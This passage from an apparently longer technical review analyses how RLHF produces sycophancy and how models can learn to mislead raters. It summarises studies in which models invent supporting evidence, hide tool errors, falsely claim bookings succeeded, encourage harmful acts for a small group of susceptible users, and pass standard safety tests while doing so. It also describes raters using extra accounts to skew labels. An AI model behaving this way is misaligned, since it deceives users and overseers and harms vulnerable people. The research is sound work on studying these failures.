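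Hao and Duan's method needs no payments, but it assumes that some raters are more accurate than others. That makes sense for factual questions but much less for disagreements about tone or values, where a low weight could silence a minority. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that raters in Hao and Duan's model try to influence the estimated preferences, whereas real raters would care about how the final model behaves. Hao and Duan tested their method in simulations.

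### Who could manipulate a model

A rater has to know roughly how the developer will use the labels to gain from misreporting, and many hired raters don't. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes employers who hide the client, the application and the purpose of the work to protect trade secrets. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, someone who had worked on Mechanical Turk for more than seven years recalls labelling aerial photographs of border crossings without being told what they were for. Raters in this position have little basis for a strategy, and pay is likely to influence them more than any wish to steer a model.

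Other raters know more. The contractors Cox interviewed knew they were working on OpenAI's models, and some of their colleagues rate replies from real ChatGPT conversations, partly for sycophancy. They may also care about the result. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own. But raters can know which model they are training without knowing how the developer will combine their labels, and one rater among thousands has little influence.

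The theory also assumes that each rater is one person who submits one set of answers. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts for AI training work, which pays much more in Europe than in the Global South. The buyers presumably want the wages, but someone who wanted influence could also use several accounts. Taking the median doesn't prevent this. If the rater who wants a formality of 6 controls two extra accounts, the answers become 2, 4, 6, 6 and 6, and the median moves from 4 to 6 even though no one has reported a false preference.

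Organised users of a released product could fit the theory better than hired raters do. They know which product they are using, can coordinate in public, and have to live with the result. If the developer trains on their thumbs-up clicks, they can also influence the model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that earlier work on incentives usually assumes contracted professionals. It proposes checking users by showing them responses from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's responses. This can filter out careless users, but a campaign whose members answer honestly on most subjects could pass the check.

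There is little evidence that any of this happens in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results without data from working raters, and Cox's article relies on a handful of interviews. Existing datasets can't easily show whether raters misreport strategically, because a false preference looks the same as a sincere minority view, and a rater who lies consistently would pass the repeat tests used to detect guessing. A more direct test would be to tell a randomly chosen group of raters how their labels will change a model, tell the others nothing, and compare the two groups' answers.

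## Why models trained on approval agree with their users

Training on approval can make a model sycophantic even when every rater is honest, as long as raters on average slightly prefer replies that take the user's side. Researchers suspected this explanation before they had good evidence for it, and in 2023 Casper and colleagues still left open how far RLHF causes sycophancy.

### The first evidence

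Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, the user doubted an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In a sample exchange, an assistant correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised when challenged and switched to India. In another test, users suggested a wrong answer but stressed that they weren't sure of it. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to have written it.

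Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause by having GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

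The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. In a test on 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the error above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the persuasive reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without fact-checking tools also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The replies were not flattering the workers themselves, so many of their errors probably came from failing to recognise a well-written falsehood.

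Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning against this reward model, but best-of-$N$ selection with the same reward model reduced two kinds. The policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

### From a rater's bias to a gap in reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training should increase or reduce sycophancy. They consider prompts that convey a false belief, for example that muscle turns into fat if you stop exercising. Each response $y$ either agrees with the belief ($A(y)=1$) or corrects it ($A(y)=0$).

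What matters in the labels is how raters judge mixed pairs, in which one response agrees and the other corrects. For each mixed pair, take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response $y_1$ to the correcting response $y_0$, and average over the pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{P(y_0\succ y_1)}\right]$$

A Bradley–Terry reward model sets the difference between two scores equal to these log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and data is unlimited, $B$ therefore equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. If raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time, this difference is about 0.5.

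Agreement can win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are

$$0.9\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.1\log\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09$$

Even when the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters imperfectly, a positive $B$ guarantees a gap in favour of agreement, as long as $B$ is large compared with the fitting error.

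Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they share the user's misconception, or because a supportive reply feels nicer even when they don't. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses. Balancing the raters' opinions wouldn't necessarily help, because the bias favours whatever the user thinks. A dataset with equal numbers of users from both sides of a debate can teach a model to agree with both.

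### When tuning increases agreement

As the formula for the optimal policy showed, tuning multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$. (Shapira and colleagues define β as the inverse of the KL penalty, so the formulas here are converted.) The change in the share of responses that agree with the false belief is

$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(A=1) = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\Big(A(y),\ \frac{\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}\Big)$$

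This is the covariance formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived for the true reward, with agreement in its place. Tuning increases agreement exactly when the agreeing responses get larger factors, on average, than the correcting ones. Since $A$ is either 0 or 1, the change simplifies to

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $p$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that agree, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ among agreeing and correcting responses.

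Suppose that every agreeing response has a reward of 1, every correction has a reward of 0.5, and $\beta = 0.5$. Then $m_1 = \exp(2)$ and $m_0 = \exp(1)$, so tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by $\exp(1)$, or about 2.7. If 30% of the reference policy's responses agree with the false belief, the share after tuning is

$$\frac{0.3\times 2.72}{0.3\times 2.72+0.7} \approx 54\%$$

If only 1% of responses agree with the user at the start, the same calculation gives 2.7%. The reward gap is the same in both cases, but a model that almost always answers correctly produces few agreeing responses for training to reinforce. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. Training therefore increases agreement most on questions where the model's initial responses are split.

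This protection weakens under strong optimisation. At $\beta = 0.1$, tuning multiplies the odds by $\exp(5)$, or about 148, which raises the 1% to 60%. Shapira and colleagues write that certainty effectively eliminates the amplification, but this is true only if the reward gap is small compared with $\beta$.

Stronger optimisation, meaning a smaller $\beta$, can also reverse the direction of the change in agreement. When $\beta$ is large, the change is approximately $\operatorname{Cov}(A,r)/\beta$, so only the average rewards matter. When $\beta$ is small, a few very high scores can determine the result. Suppose that all agreeing responses score 1, while a tenth of the corrections are excellent and score 3 and the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher average, and tuning at $\beta = 2$ raises its share from 30% to 34%. At $\beta = 0.5$, the excellent corrections reduce its share to 7%. If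 the reward model instead gives a few persuasive flatteries very high scores, stronger optimisation can turn a fall in agreement into a rise.

For best-of-$N$ selection, the matching result is

$$P_{\text{BoN}}(A=1)-P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(A=1) = N\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A(y),\,U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U(y)$ is the share of reference responses whose reward is no higher than that of $y$. Only the ranking of the responses counts here. If every agreeing response outscores every correction, even by 0.01, the selected response agrees whenever at least one of the $N$ samples does. With $p = 0.3$ and $N = 4$, that happens 76% of the time. With $p = 0.01$ it happens 4% of the time, but the figure rises to 47% at $N = 64$.

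### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using question-and-answer prompts from Sharma and colleagues' tests. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. The average reward was higher for agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and about the same for all three reward models.

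They then sorted the prompts by the direction of this gap and applied best-of-$N$ to a different model's responses. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and decreased on the others. The second model was also more sycophantic after PPO than before.

The best-of-$N$ result follows almost directly from the mathematics, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. It does show that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. The 30–40% figure is less secure because the two instructions also produced different styles, and the reward models may have favoured an encouraging tone as well as agreement. Some prompts also contained no real misconception, such as one in which the user guesses that the assistant's favourite colour is blue. Even so, the reward models favoured correction on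 most prompts, which helps explain the mixed effects of optimisation that Sharma and colleagues found.

### How far human labels favour agreement

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured when agreement was inappropriate. These researchers at Meta had a language model judge whether the user's claim was sound and how far each response endorsed it. Its verdicts matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples. They applied it to three datasets of human comparisons:

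| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters' preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where the user was right. On sound factual claims, for instance, the preference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

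That conclusion describes the labels fairly, but optimisation can magnify a small preference, as it did with the 60–40 split among raters. When the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair differed in how agreeable they were, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If a reward model reproduced that split, tuning at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of agreement by about 35. The Meta researchers themselves raise another risk, that a reward model could learn from many deserved agreements that agreement is good in general. They didn't train any models on these labels, so the size of the effect is unknown.

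The last column gives limited support to the conjecture about people who label responses to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena users vote on conversations they started, and their votes favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than the other datasets did. But the datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions to raters and the models that wrote the responses.

### An agreement penalty

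Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement on a prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, this gives $\lambda = 0.5$. Agreeing and correcting then earn the same reward, and the share of agreeing responses stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. The penalty doesn't change how the policy chooses among different corrections, so training can still favour clearer or kinder ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalised policy is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference policy.

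The penalty lowers the proxy reward from 0.77 to 0.65 in the example. It also doesn't remove the sycophancy the reference policy already had. A penalty of 1 would reduce the share to 14%, but it would move the policy further from the ordinary result. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts that convey false beliefs. This penalty controls only the average, so agreement can still rise on some prompts.

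Both versions depend on detecting agreement during training and knowing that the user's belief is false. The detector could be an AI judge, a small classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a reply can endorse a belief by leaving out the objections to it. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. If the developer can't tell true beliefs from false ones, the penalty will also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Fein and colleagues had this problem when they tried to remove the same bias from reward models that were already trained.

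Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they point to Papadatos and Freedman's earlier work, which reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one would. Developers already use related methods. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy.

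### Are positive preferences the problem?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, traces sycophancy to asking people which response is better. Their choice combines accuracy, tone, detail and other qualities, and the right balance depends on the context. Cheng argues that no finite number of choices can specify that balance, so the model learns something simpler that correlates with approval, such as agreeing with the user. If this is right, no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy. In Cheng's account, asking what is wrong with a response identifies separate errors that people can check one by one. Each error can then be prohibited, which narrows what the model may say until almost any response still allowed is acceptable.

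The covariance result doesn't support that strong a claim. If raters reliably choose corrections, $B$ is negative and the same training on preferences makes the model less sycophantic. The two kinds of feedback also aren't sharply distinct, since a rater who chooses one response rejects the other. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards, so subtracting 0.5 from every correction has the same effect as adding 0.5 to every agreement. A rater who shares the user's misconception would probably also report the correction as an error.

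Cheng's evidence comes from other people's experiments. In one, a model that learned only from penalties for wrong answers did as well on mathematics as models trained with PPO. But a program can check mathematical answers, and that reliable checking may explain the result better than the penalties do. Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude is less sycophantic because of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise outputs against written principles. Some of their results point the other way, since Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions and GPT-4 was the model least affected by users' wrong suggestions.

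Newer comparisons are also inconsistent. Several Claude models had sycophancy rates near zero in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, as Cheng would expect. But in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates of about 40–52%, depending on the measure, against 17–24% for Gemini 3 Flash. Companies' training methods differ in too many ways for either ranking to isolate the effect of negative rules.

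In an experiment that bears more directly on written rules, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for an AI judge based on values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", a prohibition that encourages sycophancy. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B against judges that emphasised each of 20 values or its opposite.

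After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the judge emphasised the value, 37.9% when the judge was neutral and 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. The difference went the same way for all 20 values and grew during training. However, the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and of 20 values chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. The effect is small, but it shows that a model can become more sycophantic without any human comparisons, partly because of a rule.

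Cheng also makes a more modest and more defensible recommendation, which is to use negative rules for factual accuracy and safety and reserve preferences for qualities such as tone and creativity. An agreement penalty is one such rule, but it still requires a reliable way to recognise the error.

### Sycophancy before and during preference tuning

Preference tuning can amplify agreement with users only if the model already produces some agreeing responses, and models start to do so early in pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites research on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. The model began to follow a user's suggested answer within the first few billion tokens of pretraining, long before it was trained on any preference data.

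Later training stages can greatly increase sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled during DPO and remained high through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Biased raters may have contributed little to this increase. The DPO data included pairs in which the preferred response came from one model and the rejected response from another. The researchers trained 15 further models on different pairings and found that the ratio between the two source models' sycophancy rates strongly predicted the result. DPO moves the policy towards the habits of the model that produced the preferred responses, apparently even when the prompts are unrelated to agreement.

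Other work disputes how much preference tuning contributes to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows factual answers, opinions and social flattery through the training pipeline and argues, as its title indicates, that preferences are not to blame. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), by contrast, cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant. The covariance formula is consistent with both views. Pretraining and instruction tuning set the starting share $p$, and preference tuning multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the reward and on $\beta$. A model family with a different starting point or different data could easily show a different pattern.

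### Recent models and their users

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 released models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. They wrote 3,298 messages from the point of view of invented users, designed to draw out sycophancy. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models, so quoting a single rate for current models is misleading. The rate averaged 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it, so models may be least likely to correct the users who most need it.

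Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate by 7 points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, which suggests the models were responding to details that matched the user. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Because the users were invented and the messages were meant to provoke, these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not rates in everyday use.

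Sycophancy is also one of three known model weaknesses that have grown over the years, according to a Stanford study that Губайловский describes in the Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Almost half of the weaknesses studied disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references.

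The best-known experiment on how this agreement affects people appeared in *Science* in March 2026, by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford. Lee's Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026) summarises the results. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for personal advice and compared the replies with people's. People endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. Many reports in English wrote "49% more often", which Lee argues is a misreading. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit stories in which most commenters had found the writer to be in the wrong.

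In the second part, with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or reconcile. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. The experiment recorded intentions and statements, and it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or how many real quarrels it prolongs.

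Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. But Shapira and colleagues cite studies by Carro and others to support the view that assistants seem less trustworthy when they rarely challenge a mistake. People may lose trust when they can see that an assistant is giving in on a fact, but not when it takes their side in an argument with a friend. If so, users' approval is a particularly poor guide to the quality of advice on personal matters, where they rarely find out that the advice was bad.

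## Whether models learn to mislead their raters

A sycophantic reply earns approval because the user likes what it says. A rater may also approve of a bad answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. Training rewards approval, so an answer that fools the rater gets the same reward as one that deserves approval. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2017, in its early experiments with human comparisons. Raters watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, but from only one camera angle. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

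The hand had no intention of deceiving anyone, and the argument doesn't depend on intentions. Suppose that a model answers correctly with probability $c$, and that raters approve a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. The chance of approval is then

$$c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose a model is right $c = 50\%$ of the time, and raters approve $a = 70\%$ of its correct answers and $f = 40\%$ of its wrong ones. They then approve 55% of its answers overall. If its wrong answers become more convincing and $f$ rises to 65%, overall approval rises to 67.5%. To reach that level through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 92% of the time. Training rewards both kinds of improvement equally, so which one the model learns depends largely on which is easier to learn.

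### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does when raters have incomplete information. An AI system produces a sequence of events $s$ with a true value $G(s)$, but the rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief $B(s'\mid O(s))$ about which events $s'$ lie behind the observation, and values it at

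$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

If the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with these values, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant. It therefore trains the policy to maximise the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, instead of the true average $J(\pi)$.

Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy's results, counting only the cases of overestimation, and let $E^-(\pi)$ be the same for underestimation. Then

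$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

If the truly best policy and the policy that looks best to the rater are each not best by the other's standard, moving from the first to the second raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$. The left side of the equation therefore goes up, and the right side must go up too, so overestimation increases, underestimation decreases, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first change deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better than it is. They call the second overjustification, because the policy sacrifices real value to make a good impression.

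One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. In a simplified version, suppose the installation succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1, skipping the installation 0, and a visible failure −1. A hidden failure is worth −2, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. When the log shows neither a success nor an error, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant skipped the installation, so the rater values that log at −0.2.

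| Assistant's choice | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.20 |
| Install normally | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Install with errors hidden | −0.20 | 0.52 |

RLHF favours hiding the errors, the worst of the three options. A more suspicious rater, who put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, would remove this incentive, because output with no error message would then look worse than output with one.

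A rater can also be too suspicious. Suppose another program always installs successfully and prints nothing. The assistant can request a long log as proof, but this annoys the user and reduces the value from 1 to 0.8. A rater who thinks silence means success only 70% of the time values silence at 0.7, below the log's 0.8, so training produces the log. A rater who knew how often the policy hid errors or skipped steps would be right on average, but training keeps changing that rate.

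The result also covers DPO, because DPO is fitted to the same choices. It assumes unlimited data, optimal policies and no KL penalty, so it shows the direction of the incentive but not how strongly a real model would respond to it.

Lang and colleagues also tried building the rater's beliefs into reward learning. In four small simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so no comparison can show how much the rater would object to switching them off. In practice, developers don't know the rater's beliefs either, though small mistakes about them do little harm when there is no such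 ambiguity. They mention alternatives, including mixing a few full inspections with many partial ones that take less effort, and letting raters question the model about what it did. Questioning the model would require a way to get truthful answers from it, which is an unsolved problem.

### An experiment with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes models better at convincing real people of wrong answers. The study used two tasks whose answers could be checked. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

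They trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO and three kinds of reward. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and a more general one on the votes of Chatbot Arena users. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This resembled how raters checked programs in a pilot study, where they used an average of only 2.4 simple tests. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

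For the evaluation, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
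|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the result there isn't a side effect of the model failing on different questions. In the formula above, $c$ stayed about the same and $f$ rose by 18 to 24 points.

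The raters' explanations suggest how this happened. The models also invented evidence before training, but it was often irrelevant or contradicted their answers. After training, the evidence they invented supported their answers. In a question about open-access publishing, the tuned model made up statistics to support the wrong option, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The tuned programming model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the tuned model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

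Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading answers before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. Most raters made more errors after the model was trained, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the tuned model.

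The raters on the reading task were struggling from the start. They had only three minutes to check 5,000 tokens, and their error rate on a two-way choice was 41–43%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment therefore measures what training does to raters who are already overloaded. This is realistic for many hired raters, but people with more time might have been harder to mislead.

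### The dispute over the experiment

The more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the reading experiment and noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. When they inspected the code, they found two problems:

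- The reward models never saw the story. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.
- The policy hardly saw the story either. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o, which they asked to check the shortened versions, found that 86–88% of them lacked the information needed to answer.

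A policy in this position can't learn to be right more often, so it can only learn to be more persuasive. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, which don't include the passage, but a reader could easily miss why this matters. The paper doesn't mention the shortened stories.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

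They also ran the new model with the old information problems put back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. This seems inconsistent with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, because changing the model or prompt had apparently been enough to remove it. Their definition is also narrower than the original claim that approval rises while correctness stays flat, and a run with accuracy near chance doesn't rule that out.

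They didn't repeat the human study, and nobody has measured how convincing the repaired model's remaining wrong answers are. At 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of its answers are still wrong, and $f$ could have risen along with $c$. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, which had the same blind spot, or on the programming task. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read.

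The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who lack time to check a long article. They said that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have the same problem. They also said that intentionality is a spectrum, and stood by their claim that they had shown unintended deception.

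The first point is partly right. Raters often judge answers about documents or actions they can't inspect, which is the situation in Lang and colleagues' theorem. But a rater who can search a passage for three minutes still has more information than a reward model that is never given the passage. And raters' limited time doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy, the change that made honest improvement nearly impossible.

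In one of the original controls, rewarding true correctness made the models more accurate, which complicates the critique a little. If that run used the same shortened stories, they must have contained some useful information. The gain could have come from the 12–14% of prompts that were still answerable.

The human measurements remain valid despite the critique, because the raters had the passage and accepted many more wrong answers after the model's training. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more convincing to people when training gives it little chance to become more accurate. It is weak evidence for the stronger claim in the paper's title, that RLHF as developers normally practise it has this effect. The programming result is more reliable because most problem descriptions were complete, but no one has yet tested it without the length limits.

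### Users instead of raters

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the incentive itself, and Carroll had earlier co-led some of the main research on a version of it that involves users. Companies can also train on users' thumbs-up clicks, which are free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and trained it with KTO, a method that learns from single responses labelled positive or negative. Training went through several rounds, each using feedback on the latest version of the model.

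In one scenario, the model tried to make a travel booking for a user and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of the trip. Here a language model learned the behaviour in Lang and colleagues' example, where an error message is hidden.

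In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted encouragement. In other scenarios, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful choice that an undecided user was considering, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

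Not every therapy user would realistically reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran the scenario with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions originally hinted that the users were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

The RLHF objective helps explain why such a small group isn't safe, because it has a separate best policy for each prompt. If a prompt reveals that a user is easy to influence, the gap between two rewards on that prompt has the same effect on the best policy whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it. A small group slows learning, because the model sees fewer examples, but it doesn't weaken the incentive.

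The main difference between users and hired raters is that a chatbot may have information about a user's history, mood and opinions, while a model in training usually has none about the rater who will judge its response. The model can therefore learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who hold their own conversations with a model are an exception, since they reveal something about themselves as they write.

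Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed standard safety data into the training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario. It did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They had another language model veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the results varied by scenario. In the booking task it stopped the false claims of success, and the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

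Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem, even in models trained on users who all rewarded bad behaviour. When 2% of users in the therapy scenario rewarded it, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. A test has to include the cues that trigger the behaviour, and only the developer can easily check the model on the kind of conversations it was trained on.

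All of these users were simulated. Testing real users would have been expensive and, for topics like drug use, hard to justify ethically. The researchers also chose scenarios in which they expected trouble, and they describe the feedback in the scenario with undecided users as unrealistic, because those users always had a good experience after making the harmful choice. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often a deployed model would learn this behaviour, but it shows that a model can find and exploit a small group of users without being told to look for them.

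### Penalising what a model admits

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another place to look for deception. Williams and colleagues prompted their trained therapy model to reason in a hidden scratchpad. There it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the facts. It sometimes wrote openly about manipulating the user but didn't mention this in its replies. Training hadn't used any written reasoning, so its effect on the model's reasoning was indirect. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

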